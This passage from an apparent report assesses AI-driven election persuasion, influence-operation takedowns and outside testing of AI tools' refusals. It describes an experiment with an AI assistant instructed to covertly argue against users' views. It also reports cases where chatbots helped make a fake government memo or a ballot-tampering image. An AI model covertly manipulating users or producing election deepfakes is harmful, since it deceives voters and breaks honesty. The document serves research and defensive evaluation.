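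Eady and colleagues warn that they cannot call the relationship causal, because people choose whom to follow. The estimates also depend heavily on very few people, since 1% of the sample is 15 respondents. The study covers only one platform and leaves out Facebook and the release of hacked material. The researchers suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which damaged trust in the election whether or not it moved any votes.

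If AI-made content spreads the same way, a takedown could prevent millions of exposures while affecting almost nobody who was undecided.

### What happens when a chatbot argues with people

Experimenters can assign people to persuasive messages at random, which avoids the problem that people choose whom they follow. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues did this with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature by Vargiu and Nai (2025), reports that the conversations moved people 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, and that about a third of that shift remained a month later. David Rand, one of the researchers,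 told Scientific American that the effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Those who had talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump model, and the equivalent gap for Trump was 2.2 points. These gaps compare people whom the models had pushed in opposite directions. Relative to people's own answers before the conversation, the gains were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 points for Trump.

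In Canada and Poland, around their 2025 national elections, the gaps were between 6 and 10 points. Much of the effect seemed to come from the model's use of facts. When the researchers told the model to avoid facts and evidence while arguing for Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, his gap shrank by about 7 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

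| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models wrote replies of 294 words on average, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

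These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that talked to voters in January would have little of its effect left by the autumn, though one that talked to them in the final week before the election might lose much less.

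Both experiments guaranteed that the conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion while people used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income at the end.

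The researchers then treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical ballot proposal. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The interval around the 1-point figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so on this measure alone the covert campaign could have had no effect or swung a close referendum. Using a more precise three-question index, the researchers detected a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations from the covert campaign, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

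The covert assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to create more chances. When it did raise basic income, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose earlier habits suggested more chances to raise the subject had more than twice as many conversations containing persuasion as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Users of the covert assistant also rated it as more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

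### Why laboratory effects do not transfer directly to feeds

Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid to pay attention, whereas people scrolling through a feed have not agreed to read anything. This difference explains much of the gap between 21 points and 1. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, only about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude chatbot in September 2026 were about elections or voting.

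AI does not seem to need a back-and-forth chat to persuade people. In three experiments with 4,829 people, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that people who only read an AI-written message changed their views, even on an assault weapons ban. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, views shifted by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, whether or not readers knew that AI had written the message. So a short AI-written message can persuade someone who reads it carefully, but people who see it in a feed may not.

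The outcomes differ too, since most people have not thought much about universal basic income but many have firm views about Donald Trump. Lin and colleagues moved preferences between Harris and Trump by 2 to 3 points, but they moved support for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points. Laboratory participants also heard one side at a time, shortly before answering, while voters hear rival messages up to the day they vote.

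Suppose an AI-written post moves an attentive reader by 5 points, a tenth of voters have it in their feeds, a tenth of those read it properly, and a fifth of the effect lasts until polling day. The shift across the electorate is then 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 points. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how a large laboratory effect can shrink to almost nothing even if the laboratory result is correct.

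Laboratory experiments could also understate the danger. People may trust an assistant they have used for months more than an unfamiliar one, and they may consult it repeatedly. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect grew over eight weeks, but they studied only one issue and gave the AI deliberately restrained instructions. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) judges that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, but finds it surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive current systems are.

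### Putting a bound on the votes

When an effect is too small to detect, researchers can still ask how large it could plausibly have been. In an invented election, 5 million people vote and the winner leads by 50,000. A fake reaches 500,000 voters. Suppose 20% of them are persuadable, meaning that they might change their vote, and the fake switches 2% of those:

500,000 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 2,000 switches

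Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 2,000 switches change the margin by 4,000 votes, less than a tenth of the lead. To wipe out the lead, the fake would have to switch 25,000 people, or 25% of the persuadable voters it reached. If it only persuaded people to stay home, each would change the margin by one vote instead of two, and it would have to persuade 50% of those voters.

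The next estimate uses the same election and the same 500,000 people, but with the shifts that Velez and colleagues measured. Those shifts are averages over everyone in the experiment, persuadable or not, so they apply to all 500,000.

| Assumed effect on the people reached | Switches | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the 100,000 persuadable voters | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 point, as in eight weeks of covert persuasion | 5,000 | 10,000 |
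| 3.7 points, the top of the interval for covert persuasion | 18,500 | 37,000 |
| 21 points, as in one open conversation | 105,000 | 210,000 |

Only the last assumption reverses the result, and it equates a post in a feed with a long conversation that everyone agreed to have. Most of the disagreement about whether AI content can swing an election is about which row is closest to real life. I think a single fake in a feed is closer to the first row than the last.

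The calculation gives a bound only if every input is set to its highest plausible value. With best guesses as inputs, it gives only a best guess. It leaves out people who hear about the fake from a friend or a news report, and it assumes that nobody switches the other way in disgust. Whether the fake could have changed the outcome depends as much on the margin as on how persuasive it was. If the lead were 2,000 votes instead of 50,000, the fake would need to switch only 1% of the persuadable voters it reached.

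No study could have confirmed the 2,000 switches by comparing the whole electorate with a similar one that the fake never reached. A shift of 2,000 in 5 million voters is 0.04 points, and by the formula above, detecting it would take 24.5 million people in each group. Even with a list of everyone who saw the fake, researchers would need about 245,000 people in each group. The bound is still useful because it also limits how much blocking the fake could have achieved.

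### Slovakia, 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to talk with a journalist about buying votes. Both denounced it as fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. It appeared during a legal moratorium on campaigning, which limited how freely the media could discuss it. Robert Fico's Smer party won, although some polls had put Progressive Slovakia level or ahead, and commentators abroad wondered whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time.

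Smer finished about five points, or 148,000 votes, ahead of Progressive Slovakia. To decide who came first, the recording would have had to switch about 74,000 people, or 2.5% of everyone who voted, directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. In a proportional system, it could also have affected the outcome by giving Fico's coalition its majority. The coalition took 79 of the 150 seats, so it would have lost its majority with four fewer. For that, at roughly 16,000 votes a seat, the recording would have had to switch about 65,000 voters from the opposition to the coalition parties. Either number is large for one recording in two days, particularly as researchers have no firm figure for how many voters heard it.

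The polls are weak evidence for a late swing. Two exit polls on election night also put Progressive Slovakia first, and their respondents had voted after the recording came out, so a swing caused by the recording should have shown up in them. Polling error explains the pattern better, since it could have inflated the party's support in both the earlier polls and the exit polls. The recording may still have lost the party some votes or made some people doubt the count, but nobody surveyed the same voters before and after its release to find out.

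### Romania, 2024

Romania's Constitutional Court went much further than any researcher has when it annulled the whole 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had placed in single figures, won the first round on 24 November with 23% of the vote. The court confirmed that result on 2 December, and two days later the president declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. The court annulled the election on 6 December, when second-round voting had already begun abroad.

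In Ruling No. 32, the court found that voters had been manipulated and equal opportunity between the candidates distorted through opaque and unlawful use of digital technologies and AI, and through undeclared campaign funding. The notes described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became highly active shortly before the vote, and about $381,000 in payments to users who promoted Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The notes mostly covered coordinated accounts and paid promotion, and contained little about AI-made content.

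The court did not estimate how many votes any of this had moved. It made a legal judgement about the process, concluding that the vote had not been free and fair because electoral rules had been breached. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone and should set out the violations and the evidence precisely.

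Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of third place, so the covert promotion would have had to win him around one in six of his votes to put him in the run-off, assuming those voters would otherwise have stayed at home or backed minor candidates. That is a far larger effect than the advertising trials would predict. But his rise was also far larger than most candidates achieve, and nobody has separated the effect of the covert promotion from the effects of his own popular videos and the public's anger at the main parties.

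The rerun in May 2025 cannot settle whether the content moved voters. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing, and George Simion, a nationalist who had allied with him, won the first round with about 41% before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. Simion's result suggests real demand for a candidate like Georgescu, though the annulment may have increased that demand.

### The advertisements of 2026

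Ten days before the US midterms, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect of AI-made advertisements was yet to be seen. After the vote, NPR ran a report headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026).

The election result is the main support for that claim. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the AI-made advertisements, according to Deck, and Republicans lost heavily. James Talarico, whom Javaid's report describes as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the campaign, won the Texas Senate race for the Democrats. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

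None of this shows what the results would have been without the advertisements. If Talarico would have won by four points without them but won by two, they cut his margin by two points, though the Republicans still lost. If voters disliked seeing an AI-made version of a real candidate, the advertisements may have widened his lead. Parties that expect a bad year may also be more willing to try new methods, so AI advertising and defeat could occur together even if neither caused the other.

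The claim may well be right, because most political advertising does little. Vargiu and Nai put its effect on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The effect of using AI instead of conventional advertisements is probably smaller still, because without AI the campaigns would presumably have spent most of the same money on conventional ones. To detect a difference of a tenth of a point between the two kinds, researchers would have to show each kind to 3.9 million voters, or survey a smaller group before and after.

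## Checking a company's claim to have stopped a campaign

Even good studies can miss a shift of several thousand votes, so companies that announce a takedown rarely say anything about votes. They say that an operation existed, that they removed its accounts and, usually, that it had reached few people. Outsiders can check parts of this without knowing how anybody voted, and their findings limit how much the takedown could have achieved. If the operators were back within a week, for example, it can have achieved little, however persuasive their posts were.

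AI developers claim to have stopped campaigns in threat reports, which describe how people misused a company's models and what its investigators did about it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including influence operations. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), an article on a small news site.

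OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, less than four weeks before the US midterms, left more public evidence than most of those reports. In it, the company announced that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts. The Russian operation, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The Iranian one, Bogus Bylines, used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles, mostly about the conflict between the US and Iran.

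| Check | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operation exist, and who ran it? | Prompts, payment and connection records, and matching content in public | The company, and sometimes other companies, governments or journalists |
| Did the company remove the accounts? | A list of accounts with the date of each ban | The company; for social media accounts, also anyone who saved the address |
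| Is the content still online? | The posts and articles themselves | Anyone who knows where to look |
| Did the operators return? | New accounts with the same habits | Each company, for its own service |
| How far had it spread? | Views, press coverage, remarks by public figures | Platforms and publishers for views; anyone for the rest |
| Would it have spread further? | Its growth before the ban, and what the ban took away | Nobody directly |

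If a claim fails one check, the later ones are often pointless. For example, if the operators had already switched to another tool, a company doesn't need to estimate how many views its ban prevented.

### Did the operation exist, and who says so?

Only OpenAI can see what its users typed, so the evidence for Dark Clark starts with the company's own account. Its investigators saw people writing prompts in Russian. These users connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia. They mostly wanted help writing reports to an unnamed superior about their work in Latin America.

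Outsiders could look for signs of the activities described in the reports. In one report, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) pointed to a Peruvian outlet, Extra, that had covered one such event. A Polish news report about the event then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera.

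The event took place and the politician responded to it. The link to the Russians is weaker, because the claim that a fake email caused the event comes from the operators themselves. A school that still had the email could settle the question.

The operators' own claims are weak evidence. OpenAI found that they had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, which is unsurprising in reports that employees write to impress a boss. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that they took credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Others had already linked both to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. OpenAI could not tell whether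 the same people ran both operations or Dark Clark's staff were claiming somebody else's work.

An evaluator with access to such reports could check a random sample of the operators' claims. Suppose the operators say they planted 40 articles, and a researcher checks ten at random and finds that the operators did plant four of them. The best estimate is that they planted 16 of the 40, though with so small a sample the number could be anywhere from 6 to 28. Anyone who accepted all 40 would overstate the campaign's reach, and probably also what the ban achieved.

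The Iranian case depends less on what operators told their superiors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the articles had appeared in about a dozen outlets, which OpenAI did not name. Journalists identified some of them. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor, a British site, and NPR found another persona's posts on the American site Daily Kos. These findings confirm that the bylines were in use, but not who was behind them. OpenAI could only say that the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running campaigns for hire.

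Companies could make this kind of checking much easier. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere, in one case crediting a paper on migration to an Australian professor of food science. The report links to several of the originals, so readers can compare them with the copies. They can also draw a new sample and repeat the exercise. If OpenAI chose its 36 articles at random, the copied share of the whole site is probably between about 81% and 99%.

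OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI said it had found no sign of the material spreading in a meaningful way beyond the operation's own activity. The finding may be right, but readers can't check it from the announcement, which names no social media accounts and gives no view counts. OpenAI also has an interest in the matter, because some of the posts blamed rising electricity prices on new data centres, which it needs.

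### Are the accounts gone, and is the content?

When a social media platform bans an account, the account's page disappears, and anyone who saved the address can confirm it, but a ban on a ChatGPT user leaves no public trace. To confirm one, outsiders would need its date and some proof from the company's logs. At present they have to take the company's word.

The date of the ban also helps show whether it stopped the campaign. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI found appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the same month as the announcement. If OpenAI banned the accounts in August, the operators kept publishing without ChatGPT, or at least without those accounts. If it banned them in October, the articles may have stopped at the same time. A researcher could check by searching for new articles under the seven bylines in the months after the announcement, although the operators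 would probably invent new pen names now that the press has published the old ones.

Anyone can check whether a campaign's content is still online. When NPR reported the ban, the fake author's posts were still up in the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without staff review, although the rules forbid impersonation. Middle East Monitor had taken down its pages about the authors.

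OpenAI does not control either website, so its ban could not remove material already published. Voters may therefore still find a false article on polling day. Researchers can check for this by saving the address of every known item on the day of the announcement, then looking again a week later and on the eve of the vote.

### Did the operators come back?

Operators who lose their accounts can open new ones or move to another company's tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described renewed activity by STORM-2035, an Iranian operation that OpenAI had first disrupted during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The October edition linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed that year to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted earlier under the name A2Z. That actor may have moved to Claude after losing ChatGPT, or may have been using both all along.

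OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that OpenAI had written about in October 2024. A year later it was producing material about Africa and the UK, and OpenAI banned its accounts again. By then the operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos, which they posted on YouTube. OpenAI could see this only because they still used ChatGPT for part of the work. If they had stopped using ChatGPT entirely, OpenAI's records would have looked the same as if the campaign had ended.

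Social media companies face the same problem with advertisers. The operators of the Russian campaign Doppelganger copied the websites of real newspapers and used Facebook ads to send people to the copies. Thomas Rid, who studies strategy at Johns Hopkins University, said on a Lawfare podcast that a page would look exactly like the Washington Post or the German paper Bild, with links to the real site and a single planted story.

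Meta announced in September 2022 that it had removed the network, which had spent more than $100,000 on advertising. The operators came back with new accounts and web addresses. In July 2023 the European Union sanctioned two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, for their part in the campaign. The research groups Check First, Reset Tech and AI Forensics found in January 2025 that the Social Design Agency had kept placing thousands of political advertisements on Meta's platforms despite the sanctions.

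When an operator replaces the accounts a company removes, the number of removals is a misleading measure of success. A company that bans 500 accounts a week while the operator opens 500 new ones will report 26,000 removals a year, even though the operator is as active as ever. A better measure is how much of the operation is live on an ordinary day. In a hypothetical case, an operator has 50 advertisements running at any time. The platform removes them all, but three days later the operator has 45 running again and keeps that number up. Over the 30 days after the takedown, there are 27 × 45 = 1,215 advertisement-days instead of 1,500. The takedown therefore prevented 19% of the activity, although the platform can truthfully say that it removed every advertisement it found.

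The calculation also shows why detection speed matters. If the platform took a day to catch each new batch and the operator took three days to replace it, advertisements would be live for one day in four, and the takedowns would prevent about three-quarters of the activity.

### How far had it spread?

Companies usually grade a campaign's impact on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo (2020) introduced in *The Breakout Scale*, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. OpenAI uses the scale and employs Nimmo, but he devised it before joining the company, and anyone with the same facts can apply it.

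Nimmo's scale tracks whether content moves from the place where operators first planted it, the insertion point, to people elsewhere. Nimmo calls each such move a breakout and wanted a better measure than raw audience figures. For example, up to 126 million American Facebook users may have seen posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency between 2015 and 2017, but that number excluded the agency's activity on other platforms and did not separate people who saw one post from people who saw hundreds.

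| Category | What has happened | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The content stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| 2 | It reaches new communities on one platform, or sits on several platforms without spreading | A pro-Chinese spam network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
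| 3 | It spreads to new communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media report it | A false story about the Qatar World Cup that Reuters briefly ran |
| 5 | A politician or celebrity amplifies it | Donald Trump's 2016 claim that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton, which Russian state media had promoted |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which senior party officials resigned |

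An operation's rating can rise or fall over time. Nimmo put the Internet Research Agency at several different levels between 2014 and 2019. In principle, an evaluator could rate an operation before a takedown and again a few months later, but the rating could also fall because the operators lost interest or funding.

Bot Mutiny and Lautman report that OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, the first operation at that level that it has reported disrupting. None of the five cases in OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI gave the International Burke Institute a low 3 because its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, while most of its other posts drew few views.

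The Peruvian story's insertion point was the schools that received the email. Coverage by Extra took it into the press, which is Category 4 on the scale. The Polish politician's response took it to Category 5, because Nimmo counts politicians as celebrities. The rating therefore rests on one remark by one member of the European Parliament. A speech by a presidential candidate would also be rated Category 5, though it would boost the story much more.

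Another rater could argue for Category 6. If the email did cause schools to hold events, that looks like a concrete action, and Nimmo gave a 6 to two rival rallies that the Internet Research Agency organised in Houston in 2016. But the invitation to one of those rallies encouraged people to bring guns, so the threat of violence contributed to that rating. OpenAI's 5 is a reasonable reading of the rules. It is based on a story about Ukraine and doesn't show whether Dark Clark's attempts to influence politics in Argentina or Bolivia had any effect, though Antoniuk reports that some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

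OpenAI gave the Iranian operation two ratings, 4 for its articles and 2 for its batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. The 4 is easier to dispute than the Russian operation's 5. Nimmo's category 4 covers traditional media, such as newspapers and broadcasters, and requires the content to appear in their main product. Bot Mutiny describes the Iranian operation's outlets as small and medium online ones. Nimmo counted it as a breakout when Russian hackers pitched stolen emails to journalists, and an editor who accepts an article from a fake author is in a similar position. But the operators published the Daily Kos posts themselves, without an editor's approval, as they might have published a comment on X.

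### What the scale leaves out

Nimmo's Breakout Scale approximates an operation's potential impact, because researchers watching a live operation cannot measure changes in opinion. A high rating therefore does not mean that anyone changed their mind. The New Hampshire robocall rates at least a 4 because the press covered it, and the FCC's ruling on AI voices was a policy response. On a literal reading, that puts the call in Category 6, alongside the leak of the Democratic Party's emails, although the call did not decide the primary.

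The robocall also rated higher on the scale because people caught it. Nimmo's categories include hostile coverage because, he argues, even a debunking can introduce an operation to a new audience. A company that publicises a campaign it has stopped can therefore raise the campaign's rating, and a rating made after the announcement would reflect both the operators' success and the company's publicity.

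Ratings also show little about scale within a category. An article is Category 4 whether it runs in one local newspaper or in every national newspaper. One outlet for the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but OpenAI would have needed the publisher's traffic figures to know how many people opened an article.

The scale works worst for operations that do not seek a mass audience. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a firm offering "influence-as-a-service" had used Claude to run fake social media personas for paying political clients. Claude wrote posts and helped decide when each persona should like, share or comment on other people's posts. None of the content went viral, but the personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts over a long period, building familiarity with them. Anthropic's investigators concluded that researchers need additional frameworks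 for operations built on relationships and community membership.

The scale can rank an operation that changes no votes above one that does. In hypothetical operation A, a senator mocks a foreign meme in front of a million followers, and nobody changes their vote. In hypothetical operation B, 200 AI-run personas each keep up private conversations with 50 undecided voters in a close district, and 2% of those 10,000 voters switch sides, which is 200 votes. Operation A is Category 5 and operation B only Category 1 or 2, but B is more worrying, given how much conversations moved people in the persuasion experiments.

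*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, takes up Anthropic's point. It proposes a framework that would also cover conversations between individuals and AI systems, the integration of fake personas into communities, and information contained in the models themselves. This framework would cover operation B, but outsiders would find it much harder to apply than the Breakout Scale. The Breakout Scale needs only public events such as a news story or a politician's post, while evidence about relationships is in private messages that platforms hold and seldom share. Even with the messages, integration is difficult to judge, because a persona that has chatted with someone for six months may have changed that person's politics or may never have discussed politics at all.

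EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, compared six frameworks for assessing impact, including the Breakout Scale and its own Impact-Risk Index, which scores individual hoaxes. It found that only these two have clear scoring instructions, and that all six involve some speculation about cause and effect. It also found that most of them do not clearly distinguish potential impact, which researchers infer from traces such as views and shares, from effective impact, which is an actual change in attitudes or behaviour. Establishing effective impact requires research on people.

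Five of the six frameworks focus on what the malicious campaign did. Only the Response-Impact Framework covers countermeasures, with indicators such as reduced amplification and greater public awareness, and EU DisinfoLab describes it as more conceptual than practical. Companies therefore have usable scales for describing a threat but no comparable scale for describing what their response achieved.

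### Would it have spread further?

A rating can't show whether a company stopped a campaign, because it describes how far the operation got before the company acted. One kind of evidence that can help is whether the content was still reaching new viewers at that point. Suppose a false post will eventually draw 100,000 views, half of them on the first day, with the number halving each day after that. Removing it after one day prevents 50,000 views. Removing it after three days prevents 12,500, and after a week fewer than 800. A platform that reports only "post removed" leaves out how long the post was up, although its logs contain that information.

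The other thing to check is what the ban took away from the operators. In most cases that OpenAI saw, the Dark Clark operators did not use ChatGPT to make campaign material. They used it for reports to their superior, and for some translation, editing and fake documents. The ban left in place the Social Research Center, a front organisation that they ran under the false name Mia Clark. According to Lautman, the centre had published more than 60 articles, many of them original research, by paid staff who did not know they were working for Russians. Losing ChatGPT would have slowed the operators' paperwork but done little to stop a network of paid researchers.

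Publishing the report may have done more than the ban. Once the centre's staff knew who was paying them, they could leave. Editors learned which authors were fake, and Middle East Monitor took down its author pages. Evaluators should therefore treat the ban and the report's publication as separate mitigations, since a company could do either without the other. To estimate the effect of publication, they could ask the outlets how many pitches they received from the same people afterwards and how many they rejected.

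The Iranian operators depended more on AI. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles and write pitches to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled much more to sound authentic. The operators produced almost 100 articles in about 15 months, or six or seven a month. If they would have kept up that pace, the ban prevented only about six articles in the 26 days between the announcement and the midterms, most of them presumably about the conflict with Iran. Even that estimate generously assumes that the ban stopped the operators completely and that they found no replacement.

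The people OpenAI banned had other AI tools to choose from. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft plans for influence campaigns. In July 2026, a separate investigation found that Politology had been paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. These may not be the same people OpenAI banned, but both cases show that an operator does not have to rely on a single company.

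OpenAI has also argued that AI does little to extend an operation's reach. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which announced the company's May 2024 findings, claimed that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased the operators' audience. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported Nimmo's explanation that AI helps operators produce more and translate better but does not solve their main problem, distribution.

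If a company's tools added nothing to an operation's reach, taking them away should not reduce its audience much, so the company cannot easily claim that banning the operators protected large numbers of people. Both claims can be true if the ban came before the operators had found a way to distribute what they were making. OpenAI made roughly that case about the International Burke Institute, which it considered important more for its infrastructure than for its audience. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast, and supporting it would take evidence about similar operations that nobody stopped, such as how many stayed small. The record since 2024 gives some guidance. Most of the operations that OpenAI has rated publicly were small when it found them, and OpenAI's comparison of its 30 cases suggests that the ones that reached further were those that got their content into real media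 outlets.

### Checking a promise made in advance

Twenty technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, signed the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, and others joined later. The signatories made eight commitments for that year's elections, including to seek to detect deceptive AI election content on their platforms, to respond to it appropriately, and to be open with the public about their policies.

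The Accord set no benchmarks and did not require anyone to report, so outsiders cannot show that a company broke most of its commitments. For example, a platform that found one deepfake and a platform that found ten thousand would both have met a commitment to seek to detect them. The checks above work on a takedown because a company has said that it removed particular accounts on a particular occasion, and the Accord's wording is not that specific.

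The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, assessed the signatories' performance in February 2025 and took their statements as true. This is a fair way to find out which companies said they had acted on which commitments, but it gives them credit for what they publish, whether or not the measures worked.

Relying on companies' public statements can make the score too high or too low. Suppose 25 companies each made eight promises, for 200 in all, and their statements describe action on 120. Taken at face value, those statements give a score of 60%. If an auditor finds that a quarter of the 120 measures never worked, the score drops to 45%. If the auditor also finds 30 useful measures that companies never mentioned, the score returns to 60%, but the list of companies that kept their promises would be different.

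A commitment becomes checkable once it contains a number and a date. A platform could promise, for example, to label 80% of a set of test videos within 24 hours of upload and publish the result every month until polling day. Outside researchers could then post the videos and time the labels themselves.

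## Testing AI tools from outside

Researchers can measure some mitigations without help from the company that runs them. They send an AI tool requests it should refuse, or questions it should answer correctly, and count how often it fails. These tests show what the tool does for anyone who asks. Threat reports cover only the users a company caught. Many of the tests check refusals, which act at the production link. Others check whether chatbots correct false claims or recognise AI-made images, which matters at the belief link.

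### How a test works

Testers first choose the tools and record their exact versions, because two versions of one product can behave differently. In its first round of tests in 2026, the Brennan Center found that a slower version of ChatGPT refused to make a realistic fake Department of Homeland Security memo, while a faster version helped make one (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

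How the testers connect to a tool matters too. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism, tested six AI models on election questions. It reached five of them through interfaces meant for software developers (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). These interfaces may lack the election safeguards that companies add to their consumer apps, so the test could have missed the mitigations that protect ordinary users.

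Next, the testers write their requests and scoring rules, ideally before they see any answers. They should also keep some requests unpublished. After NPR told Microsoft which searches had gone wrong in a 2026 test, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for those searches. Anyone who repeated the test with the same searches would find an improvement, even if Bing handled similar searches as badly as before.

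A tool can answer the same request differently on different tries, so testers need to repeat each request. ISD ran each prompt once, and its researchers therefore describe the differences between models as "indicative rather than exact".

The people who score the answers should not know which tool produced them, in case they favour one they trust. They also need a rule for partial refusals. When the Brennan Center asked the image generator Runway to show someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway produced the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. A scorer might count that as a success for the safeguard, but Google's Gemini then changed the mail to ballots.

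Finally, the testers publish the failure rate, the number of trials and the scoring rules. They can leave out any wording that got past a refusal, because readers don't need it to judge the result.

### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a tool refuses all 60 forbidden requests in a test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 independent trials is (1 − p)^60. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result one time in 20 is the solution of

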